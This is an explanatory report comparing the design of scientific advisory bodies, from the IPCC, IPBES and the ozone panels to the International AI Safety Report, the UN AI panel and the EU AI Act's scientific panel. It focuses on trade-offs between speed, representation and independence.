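# How international scientific advisory bodies on AI are designed: speed, representation and independence

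## What is a scientific advisory body, and why is one for AI hard to design?

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts that governments or an international organisation formally ask to assess the evidence on a subject. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has two such international bodies. The first is a team of experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that writes the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a review of research on the most capable AI systems. Governments commissioned the report after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The second is a scientific panel of 40 experts (the UN AI panel), which the United Nations General Assembly established in August 2025.

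These bodies produce assessments, which are structured judgements of existing research. Experts collect the studies on a question, weigh their methods, compare results that conflict, and state how confident a reader can be in each conclusion. The UN has done this since 1955, when the General Assembly created a committee on the effects of atomic radiation. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) write that the committee evaluates sources of radiation and the harm they do, while other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings to set safety standards. They credit this separation with keeping the committee trusted through decades of geopolitical tension. The drawback is that the committee depends on others to act, and its mandate bars it from discussing economics or policy options.

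Assessment is easy to confuse with testing, policy advice and regulation. If the question is whether an AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a testing laboratory runs trials on the model and records the results. An advisory body assesses the results of many such trials, together with research on what else a novice would need, and draws an overall conclusion. A policy adviser recommends how a government should respond to the danger, and a regulator imposes rules and penalises companies that break them.

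The distinction between assessing and recommending is the hardest to maintain. The second edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no specific policy recommendations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in its *Preliminary Report*, calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Yet the same report names a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, which is mild but closer to advice than to a finding.

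### The choices a designer has to make

Anyone setting up such a body has to settle eight matters:

1. Who commissions the advice. The commissioning body sets the terms and can usually end the arrangement.
2. Who sets the questions, which may be the commissioning body, the experts or the policymaker who wants an answer.
3. Who selects the experts, from what pool, and who may nominate candidates.
4. Who writes the text: the appointed experts themselves, a smaller writing team, or staff.
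5. Who reviews the drafts, and whether the writers must answer the comments.
6. Who approves the text, meaning whose consent it needs before publication.
7. Who hosts the body and employs its secretariat, the staff who organise the work and sometimes help to draft.
8. Who pays.

Different people can hold these powers, and much of the work of designing an advisory body is deciding who holds which. For example, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the Safety Report, but the writers decide what to do with the advisers' comments.

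Designers make these choices to achieve speed, representation and independence. Speed is how soon after evidence appears the body can weigh it properly and present it to policymakers. It depends on how often the body publishes and on how long before publication it stops considering new research (the evidence cut-off). If a body publishes every February with a cut-off at the start of December, its newest evidence is about two months old on release, but readers wait fourteen months for its view of a study that comes out the day after the cut-off.

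Representation is the degree to which the people who choose the questions, write the text and approve it come from the countries, disciplines and social groups that the findings concern. It can come from seats for governments or from seats for people who know a place or a field. Members of the UN AI panel, for example, serve in a personal capacity, so a Ugandan computer scientist on it can bring knowledge of Uganda without speaking for its government.

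A scientific advisory body is independent if its writers are free to reach and publish findings that a government, a host, a donor or a company under assessment would rather not see. A practical test is to ask who could delete or soften a sentence in its report. A body can be independent of one of these parties without being independent of the others. Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN AI panel was designed to keep out undue influence from governments, the private sector and the United Nations itself. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls wide agreement about companies' influence but a sharp dispute about governments' influence.

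### Why policymakers believe and use advice

The standard account comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues' *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and a follow-up journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). The group studied groundwater management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international agricultural research, and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information must be salient, credible and legitimate before anyone acts on it.

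Salience means that the information bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time to inform it. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. Credibility means that the user believes the information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Few users can check this themselves, so they judge by who took part, how the work was done and whether the same people were right before. Legitimacy means that the user believes the process was unbiased and fair, and took account of the user's values, concerns and circumstances.

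Different audiences can judge the same advice differently on all three qualities. Cash and colleagues also argue that advice that falls below a threshold on any one quality is likely to fail, however well it does on the other two. They cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was written mainly for the countries in the UN biodiversity convention. Those countries largely ignored it because it dealt with questions that did not interest them. The IPCC had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists and perspectives it included.

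Improving one quality of an advisory body's work can harm another. Suppose fifteen governments ask twenty security specialists, all from five rich countries, whether current AI models help amateurs break into hospital networks. The specialists finish in four months, other researchers find the work sound, and several health ministers use it immediately. But officials from countries with nobody in the group object that their hospitals run older equipment, that no one asked them about it, and that they see no reason to act on a report about other countries' hospitals. The group then adds thirty experts from those countries and lets every government comment on a new draft. The new experts improve the science by bringing records of break-ins that the original group had never seen. But the revision takes another eleven months, and by then attackers have moved on to newer models and the report's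 main tests cover models that few people still use. One government has also pressed the group to tone down a passage about a software supplier, and researchers who hear of it start to doubt the rest of the report. The changes make the group's work more legitimate but less salient and somewhat less credible.

Practitioners report the same pattern. Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, held two workshops of eleven people each and eight interviews with scientists and policymakers who had worked on biodiversity advice. They identified several trade-offs, including one between speed and quality: publishing too early can damage trust, while including every interest and school of thought can delay the advice until it is too late. The sample is small and the study did not address AI directly, though this trade-off does not depend on the subject.

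Speed mostly serves salience, representation mostly serves legitimacy, and independence mostly serves credibility. The match is loose, because independence can also reduce salience if scientists whom nobody in government can influence end up answering questions that nobody in government has. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, call the three concepts hazy, with a variety of meanings. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, which draws on more than seventy interviews in the urban water sector, argues that the three terms reflect what scientists care about, and that policymakers look for applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. The terms are useful for naming what a design gains or loses, but they are a poor basis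 for scoring it.

### What is different about AI

Evidence about AI goes out of date within months. The UN AI panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year. Over six years, roughly one IPCC cycle, even the slower rate would multiply it more than a thousandfold. This is not a forecast, but it shows why nobody proposes a six-year cycle for AI. Test scores also rise quickly. In July 2026 the panel reported a best score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, up from 8% sixteen months earlier. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the leading score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, so a report that relied on the earlier figure would have badly understated the best models' ability within eighteen months.

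Much of the evidence also comes from the companies under assessment, so even independent advisers depend on them for facts. An outside researcher needs the developer's consent to examine the inner workings of a closed AI model, whereas a climate scientist can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to figures the UN AI panel uses, and the panel found that companies largely design the methods for testing the safety of their own systems. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have incentives to withhold important information.

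Experts also disagree about the largest risks, and reading more research will not settle every disagreement. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the ones that AI removes, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Early data are mixed. The UN AI panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations, but also Danish figures that show almost no effect. Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence on dangers from future systems consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Experts also dispute how much weight such evidence deserves, so the choice of experts can change an advisory body's conclusions.

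Finally, the UN AI panel judges that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the leading models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. An advisory body can therefore recruit members from every region and still base its technical findings on tests from two or three countries. The same gaps make an international body more valuable to the other countries, because a government without its own testers has few other sources of such assessments.

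Both AI bodies call this predicament an "evidence dilemma". The Safety Report warns that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The UN AI panel puts more stress on delay, warning that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decision. Their agreement adds only limited support, because the UN panel cites the Safety Report for the idea, and Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. The reasoning is still sound on its own. An advisory body cannot make slow harms appear sooner, but it can shorten the delay between a study and its readers and tell them which gaps in the evidence are likely to close soon.

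### Three designs

An assessment panel is a standing body that produces repeated assessments with wide participation by countries and experts. The usual models are the IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity. Governments help set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. According to Oweke, an assessment cycle takes six to seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES.

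An advisory network links experts or institutions that answer policymakers' questions as they arise. It has no fixed list of subjects, so it can respond quickly and stay close to a real decision. The danger is that nobody looks into a problem until a policymaker thinks to ask about it. Sarkki and colleagues found this danger in advice that follows policy demand too closely.

A short-cycle expert report is a synthesis that experts lead and publish at least once a year, without government approval of the text. The Safety Report is the leading example. Governments commission it and nominate advisers, but the chair and writers decide the final text.

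The table sets out the typical form of each design.

| Design choice | Assessment panel | Advisory network | Short-cycle expert report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions | Member governments together | The policymaker with a question | A group of governments |
| Who sets the questions | Governments, with advice from experts | The same policymaker, often in discussion with the experts | The chair and writers, within a broad mandate |
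| Who selects the experts | Governments nominate; a small elected group (the bureau) directs the choice | Coordinators, from the network's members | The chair's team for writers; governments for advisers |
| Who writes | Large teams of scientists | A few experts suited to the question | One compact writing team |
| Who reviews | Outside experts and governments | Other experts, if time allows | Outside experts, government nominees, companies and civil society |
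| Who approves | Governments, for the summary | The network or its host | The chair |
| Who hosts | Usually a UN organisation | A university, academy or public agency | A government or research institute |
| Who pays | Mostly governments, through voluntary contributions | The host, a donor or the policymaker | Mainly the host government |
| Usual time to an answer | Several years | Weeks to months | About a year |

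The UN AI panel combines features of an assessment panel, a short-cycle report and an advisory network. Like an assessment panel, it was created by a body of all the world's governments. Its members publish every year and had full discretion over their first text, as with a short-cycle report. Between annual reports they may issue thematic briefs, which are short papers on one pressing issue, much as an advisory network would.

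## How do long-running assessment panels work, and why do they take years?

Hundreds of volunteer scientists write the IPCC's assessments, on terms that its 195 member governments set. According to the *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and adaptation to them, and Working Group III ways to limit it. In each cycle, every group publishes a long report with a short summary for policymakers, and a synthesis report then combines the three. The Sixth Assessment ran from October 2015 to March 2023. Working Group I finished first, in August 2021, and the IPCC has published enough about the group's work for an outsider to follow it from start to finish.

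### From outline to publication

Governments first decide what a report will be about. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2018), governments, observer organisations and members of the bureau nominate people for a scoping meeting, and the bureau picks the participants, who draft an outline. The plenary then decides whether to produce a report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget. The scoping meeting for the Sixth Assessment took place in Addis Ababa in May 2017, and the plenary approved the outlines that September, according to the IPCC. The approved outline fixes the report's topics but not its findings, and the finished report has to conform to it.

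On 15 September 2017, the IPCC gave governments, observer organisations and bureau members six weeks to nominate authors. The bureaus of the working groups met in January 2018 to choose from the nominees. They may also add experts who were not nominated but whose publications they know. Under the rules, they should aim for a range of scientific views, regions and genders, and a mix of people with and without IPCC experience. Working Group I ended up with 234 people from 64 countries, 41% of them from developing countries or economies in transition. They included 31 coordinating lead authors, who ran the chapters, 167 lead authors, who wrote most of the text, and 36 review editors, whose job was to check that the authors properly considered every substantive comment.

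The authors assessed about 14,000 publications and took their text through three rounds of comment, which the IPCC has counted:

- Experts reviewed the first draft of the chapters between 29 April and 23 June 2019 and sent 23,462 comments.
- Governments and experts together reviewed the second draft from 2 March 2020. The IPCC had meant to close this round on 26 April, but the pandemic pushed the date to 5 June. It brought 51,387 comments.
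- Governments alone commented on the summary for policymakers between 4 May and 20 June 2021, and sent 3,158 comments.

That makes 78,007 comments, or nearly 400 for each of the 198 chapter authors. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers, so readers can check how an objection was handled. In the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), authors complained that outdated tools left them merging spreadsheets and sometimes answering the same comment twice.

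Because new research kept appearing, the IPCC's Working Group I excluded from its final text any paper that no journal had accepted by 31 January 2021. The newest studies in the report were therefore about six months old when it came out.

In the last steps, governments *approve* the summary and *accept* the full report, terms the IPCC uses in a special sense. Approving a text means that government delegates discuss it line by line and agree on every line. Governments accept a text when they agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without going through the wording. For Working Group I, the summary ran to about 30 pages and the full report to about 2,500.

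The IPCC held its first online approval session, for Working Group I, from 26 July to 6 August 2021. In such a session, the co-chairs put a sentence on the screen and any delegation may ask for a change. Chapter authors attend and can tell delegates whether a new wording still fits the evidence. If the argument continues, a smaller group rewrites the sentence and brings it back. The chair moves on once nobody objects.

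Suppose a draft sentence states that heavy rain has become more frequent over most land regions, and a delegate points out that her region has hardly any rain gauges. The authors might add that the finding covers only regions with enough data, because their chapter supports that qualification. They would resist deleting the finding, because the chapter gives no reason to. Governments get softer wording and omissions in these sessions, but they cannot properly approve a summary that contradicts the underlying report.

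After the session, the authors may adjust the chapters to match the approved summary. They must list these changes in writing and may otherwise make only minor edits. The whole panel then accepts the report. It can note substantial disagreements but can't reopen the summary, because every government could attend the session that approved it. Working Group I finished on 6 August and its report was launched on 9 August, according to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC made easy* (2023). Defenders of this laborious procedure usually argue that a government that has agreed to every line finds it awkward to dispute the science in later negotiations.

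Nominating and selecting the authors took about four and a half of the 51 months between the scoping meeting and approval, and the three review periods together took about six and a half. Line-by-line approval, the most conspicuous part of the process, took only two weeks. Volunteers with other jobs spent most of the remaining time reading, drafting, revising and answering comments, and they had only four lead author meetings. The pandemic and a crowded programme slowed them. The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021) lists three special reports and a revision of the guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories in the same cycle.

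Assessments used to be faster. Carbon Brief, a specialist climate news site, gives the dates of every cycle in its *Q&A* on the standoff over the next reports. Working Group I published its first report 21 months after the IPCC first met in 1988. In the sixth cycle, its report took 70 months. Governments controlled the process both times, so their control can't be the whole explanation. The literature has grown enormously, and the number of authors and the amount of review have grown with it.

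### The scale for confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors have to express uncertainty in fixed terms, so that "likely" means the same in a chapter on rainfall as in a chapter on ice. The current system has two scales and comes from a guidance note that Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote for lead authors in 2010.

Confidence is a judgement about how well the research supports a finding. The chapter team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then chooses one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement leads to high or very high confidence. There is no formula for the cases in between, so the team has to discuss them.

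Likelihood is a probability. Authors give one only where they can estimate it, from statistics, from models or from their own expert judgement.

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
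| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, use both scales. The Fifth Assessment gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Working Group I later narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence, meaning that it saw at least a two-in-three chance that the true figure was in that range and considered the research behind this judgement strong. It also gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper. A single number would not have shown that the group was more confident in the lower limit than in the upper one.

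Readers don't always interpret these terms as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers to assign probabilities to the terms in sentences from IPCC reports. The volunteers chose values too close to 50%, reading "very likely" as well below 90%, and giving them the official table did not solve the problem. Printing the numerical range beside the term helped more, and any panel that adopts the scale could easily do this.

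### Does consensus make the findings too cautious?

In *The limits of consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that when IPCC authors disagree about how bad something could get, the wording they all accept may leave out what the most worried among them believe. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues added in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientific culture contributes, because researchers value restraint and expect a false alarm to hurt them more than understating a danger would. On this view, scientists become cautious while drafting, well before any government delegate sees the text.

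Sea level is the standard example. In 2007 Working Group I projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The group left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because published research gave no sound basis for estimating it. It disclosed the omission and wrote that it could not exclude larger values, but many readers still took 59 centimetres as the worst case. Six years later, using better ice models, the group projected a likely range that reached 98 centimetres for the highest emissions scenario.

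Defenders of the IPCC reply that its rules oblige authors to identify differing views that have significant scientific support, so consensus need not silence minority views. They add that practice has changed. In 2021 Working Group I wrote that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and attached low confidence to the figure. They also argue that projections do not always err on the low side. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, some of them from IPCC reports, with observed temperatures. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did after correction for emissions and other influences that had differed from the modellers' assumptions. The IPCC's 1990 projection had been too warm.

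The temperature study tests models rather than drafting committees, so it answers only part of the criticism. Still, the two sides are closer than they look, because consensus drafting seems to work well where evidence is plentiful but to understate the danger where evidence is thin and the worst outcomes are very bad. Much of the research on future AI systems is similarly thin, so an AI panel has more reason than most to report minority views.

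### The timetable dispute in the Seventh Assessment

The Seventh Assessment cycle began in July 2023, and governments have still not agreed when its three main reports should appear. In earlier cycles, governments took between 7 and 23 months to settle this. At a plenary in Istanbul in January 2024, they chose 2029 for the synthesis report. Most also backed an accelerated timetable for the working groups, but a few "strenuously objected", according to *IPCC*, Carbon Brief's account of the meeting. One attendee said the resistance came mainly from Saudi Arabia, China and India.

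The argument is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that countries hold every five years under the Paris Agreement. The second one ends at the UN climate summit in November 2028, and reports published later cannot inform it. At the plenary in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) gives the dates.

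| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Finished before the stocktake ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | I and II |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | I only |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

The disagreement is over the dates of the impacts and mitigation reports, since hardly anyone contests the date of the physical science report. The fastest and slowest options finish only ten months apart.

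India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for more time. They argue that experts and officials in poorer countries need longer to prepare and review the reports, and that overlapping review periods would overwhelm small teams. A later evidence cut-off would also allow the reports to include more research from those countries. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, told *Africa Climate Insights* that the schedule "does not provide adequate time for developing countries to conduct research". Saudi Arabia also argues that the IPCC's job is broader than informing the stocktake.

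The other side disputes nearly all of this. The co-chairs say they deliberately overlapped the reviews so that experts could see both drafts at once. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, cited the IPCC's governing principle that sessions should be coordinated, as far as possible, with related international meetings. Saint Kitts and Nevis noted that the seventh cycle has fewer special reports than the sixth. According to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, the least developed countries and the small island states wanted all three reports by 2028, as did many developed countries, so the split is not between rich and poor countries.

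Both camps can find support in the dates. The bureaus chose the authors in August 2025, so under option 1 Working Group III would have 37 months from selection to approval. It had 51 in the Sixth Assessment, though that period included the pandemic. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but also called some of the comments on inclusivity legitimate. That seems fair, because a government that wants to keep awkward findings out of a negotiation will ask for the same delay as one whose three climate officials can't review two reports at once.

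Attempts at compromise have gone badly. The February 2025 plenary in Hangzhou finished more than 30 hours late (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025). In Lima that October, the co-chairs offered longer review periods, but positions stayed as entrenched as before (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025*, 2025). Addis Ababa was the sixth failure in a row. Skea suspended the session and called it a "profound disappointment" (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026).

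By then the dispute had spread to the budget. A budget has to provide for author meetings and reviews in particular months, so some countries objected to proposals that seemed to favour one timetable. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat may not use even the money it already has for author meetings or panel sessions. Governments met again online in early December 2026. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". The governments postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a plenary in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC's press release presented the outcome positively. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the release "misleading" because the work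 will go on "under very difficult conditions".

The online format also made it harder to take part. More than 30 African countries had warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

Authors have kept drafting during the dispute, so it has not yet delayed the scientific work. But Skea had said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, and the Singapore meeting comes too late for that. Because the plenary works by consensus, a few governments can delay a report without changing its text. A similar panel on a faster-moving subject would benefit from fixing the publication date in its founding document, so that nobody can reopen the question every six months.

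### IPBES and the ozone panels

IPBES, which governments founded in 2012, closely follows the IPCC's design. Its plenary of member governments requests assessments, approves their scope, goes through each summary line by line and accepts the chapters. The main difference is who runs the work between plenaries. At the IPCC, a single elected bureau of scientists guides the reports and chooses the authors. At IPBES, a bureau of ten handles administration and money, while a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel of 25, five from each UN region, chooses the authors and oversees the reviews. This keeps budget questions somewhat separate from scientific ones, although the plenary elects both groups and still makes all the important decisions.

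IPBES assessments take less time than the IPCC's. The first, on pollinators, took about two years and came out in 2016. The *Global Assessment*, which estimated that around a million species face extinction, took three years, from 2016 to 2019. IPBES is faster partly because it takes one subject at a time and doesn't have to coordinate three parallel volumes, as the IPCC does. Even the two-year assessment included line-by-line approval, so that procedure evidently allows a much faster schedule than the IPCC's, though two years would still be slow for AI.

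The panels of the Montreal Protocol differ more from the model. The protocol is the 1987 treaty under which countries have phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 6 requires the parties (the countries that have joined) to review their controls against the latest evidence at least every four years, and to convene expert panels for these reviews. There are now three panels, covering atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. They advise the parties to a single treaty, who have a defined list of chemicals to control and decisions to make at every annual meeting.

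Governments do not approve the panels' reports. For the main scientific assessment, authors draft chapters, other scientists review them, and the authors then meet to agree on the executive summary. The panels send their reports to the parties through the treaty's secretariat. Governments can question the findings, ask for more work or ignore the advice, but they have no session for rewriting the reports.

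The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel also reports every year and answers specific questions. For example, when a country's strawberry growers said they still needed methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, their government could apply for an exemption. A committee of the panel then checked whether the growers had a workable alternative and recommended an amount, and the parties decided. Recommending an amount goes beyond the IPCC's "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" rule. It seems to cause little trouble, because the parties have already agreed on the goal and the panel advises only on how to reach it. AI governance has no treaty that sets such a goal, so a panel that recommended limits on AI models would be entering an unresolved political dispute.

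### Have governments acted on the findings?

An assessment's influence is easiest to trace in the text of an agreement. Carbon Brief notes that observers credit the Fifth Assessment with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal, to hold warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. One visible route was a formal series of meetings between 2013 and 2015, in which negotiators questioned IPCC authors. The report on those meetings said governments should treat 2°C as a line to defend, not as a safe level. However, small island states had already been campaigning for 1.5°C for years, so the assessment strengthened an existing demand.

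The final decision of the first global stocktake, which ended in Dubai in 2023, also repeats the Sixth Assessment's finding that keeping to 1.5°C requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors took part in the workshops and challenged countries that made claims the evidence did not support. Climate Analytics (2025) adds that many countries with fossil fuel interests tried and failed to keep the panel's conclusions out. The institute campaigns for the faster timetable, so it has an interest in this account. But governments' three-year fight over a publication date also suggests that they think the reports make a difference.

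The figure has not led to a fall in global emissions, which were higher in 2024 than in 2019. De Pryck describes the stocktake as a political process in which scientific findings are one input. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, thinks that even timely reports would not change countries' basic calculation of their interests.

The record for biodiversity is shorter but similar. The global framework that governments adopted in Montreal in 2022 cites the IPBES *Global Assessment* in its opening section, and the pollinator report prompted a group of countries, led by the Netherlands, to form a coalition and promise national pollinator strategies. Both are evidence that governments read the assessments and found them useful, but it is much harder to establish whether any species is better off as a result.

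The ozone panels have the strongest case, because their treaty connects assessments to decisions. Under Article 2, the parties may use the panels' assessments to tighten controls on chemicals already on the list. If they can't reach consensus they may vote, and the new limits bind every party without further ratification. In 1987 the parties had agreed only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Two years later the first panels reported that the damage was worse than expected and that industry could give up nearly all use of the controlled CFCs by 2000. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the technology assessments much of the credit, because they showed governments and companies which substitutes already worked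 in each sector.

The Montreal Protocol's panels can also respond quickly. In May 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. That November the parties to the protocol asked the scientific and technology panels to investigate, and a task force of the technology panel delivered its final report within ten months. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. A monitoring network had detected the rise, and the panels' role was to work out what kind of illegal production and use could explain it.

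Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than climate change. Only a few companies made the chemicals responsible, substitutes were found quickly, and the largest producers came to favour a worldwide phase-out that would bind their competitors too. The IPCC could not have gained those advantages by changing its procedures.

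## How do advisory networks answer policymakers' questions?

Advisory networks routinely answer practical questions from policymakers. For example, a government asked the ozone treaty's technology panel whether the country's strawberry growers could manage without methyl bromide. When a minister or official asks something, staff turn it into questions that research can settle or at least narrow, and the network finds people who know the subject. Most of the time saved comes from setting up the network beforehand, so that rules and funding are already in place when a question arrives.

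### The European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has run a Scientific Advice Mechanism since 2015. It appoints seven senior scientists, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, to make recommendations to it. SAPEA, a consortium of European academy networks, reviews the evidence for them. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, funds SAPEA.

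A question goes through four steps: request, scoping, evidence review and opinion. In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, asked how the Commission could speed up the responsible uptake of AI in science. A scoping paper divided her question into narrower ones. One part, on how AI might change research, was due by the end of 2023, according to the Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024). To meet that deadline, SAPEA brought together 27 scientists, technologists and other experts for two days in October.

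A working group led by two AI researchers, Anna Fabijańska of Lodz University of Technology and Andrea Emilio Rizzoli of the Dalle Molle institute in Switzerland, carried out the main evidence review. SAPEA (2024) describes its role as supplying independent evidence reviews, on which the chief advisers base their recommendations. Three of the seven advisers prepared the opinion: a nanomaterials specialist, a historian of Christianity and a professor of biorobotics. The Commission had appointed them to advise on any scientific subject, so they needed the consortium to find people who worked on this one.

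All seven advisers endorsed the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' opinion, *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), which is dated 27 March 2024 and covers evidence up to that month. Vestager and Iliana Ivanova, the research commissioner, received it with the evidence review on 15 April, according to European Interest's *A new European institute for AI in science*. The work had taken nine months.

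Unlike the IPCC, the chief advisers are supposed to recommend policies. They advised the Commission to support a publicly funded, multi-site institute for research with AI and to create a European council for AI in science alongside it. SAPEA publishes its evidence review separately, so a reader can accept the evidence and still oppose the institute. The advisers also wanted a permanent EU unit to monitor AI developments, which was sensible because their own opinion describes the evidence as of March 2024 and has no scheduled update.

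The Commission took up the advisers' main idea. In July 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a European AI research council, and in October 2025 the Commission adopted a strategy for AI in science. The strategy centres on RAISE, a virtual institute intended to pool computing power, data, researchers and funding. RAISE closely resembles the advisers' proposal, though European AI researchers had been calling for a shared institution modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory, since 2018. The strategy came eighteen months after the advice, twice as long as the advisers had taken to answer, so faster advice would have helped only a little.

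### The EU AI Act's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and Article 68 provides for a panel of independent experts to help enforce it. The panel mainly advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. National authorities that supervise AI products may also ask the panel for help through the AI Office. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the panel.

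The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission chooses them from experts who apply through a public call. It must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. At least four-fifths of the members must come from those countries. The Commission's published list has at least one member from each of the 27 EU countries and none from Liechtenstein. Eleven members, including Bengio, come from other countries, one fewer than the maximum.

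Members serve in a personal capacity. During their term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees of AI providers can serve. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, sits on the panel. Members also declare other interests, including relevant ones of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

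The AI Office usually starts the work. The Commission consults the panel's chair and then picks two contributors and a rapporteur, who leads the task. Members can also act on their own initiative, and the regulation sets a different threshold for each power.

| What members want to do | How many of the 60 must agree | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing with outside parties | 3 | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
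| Obtain information from an AI company | 20 | The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
| Send a "qualified alert" | 31 | The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to use its powers or close the alert |

The panel's most unusual power is the qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the Act's test for systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

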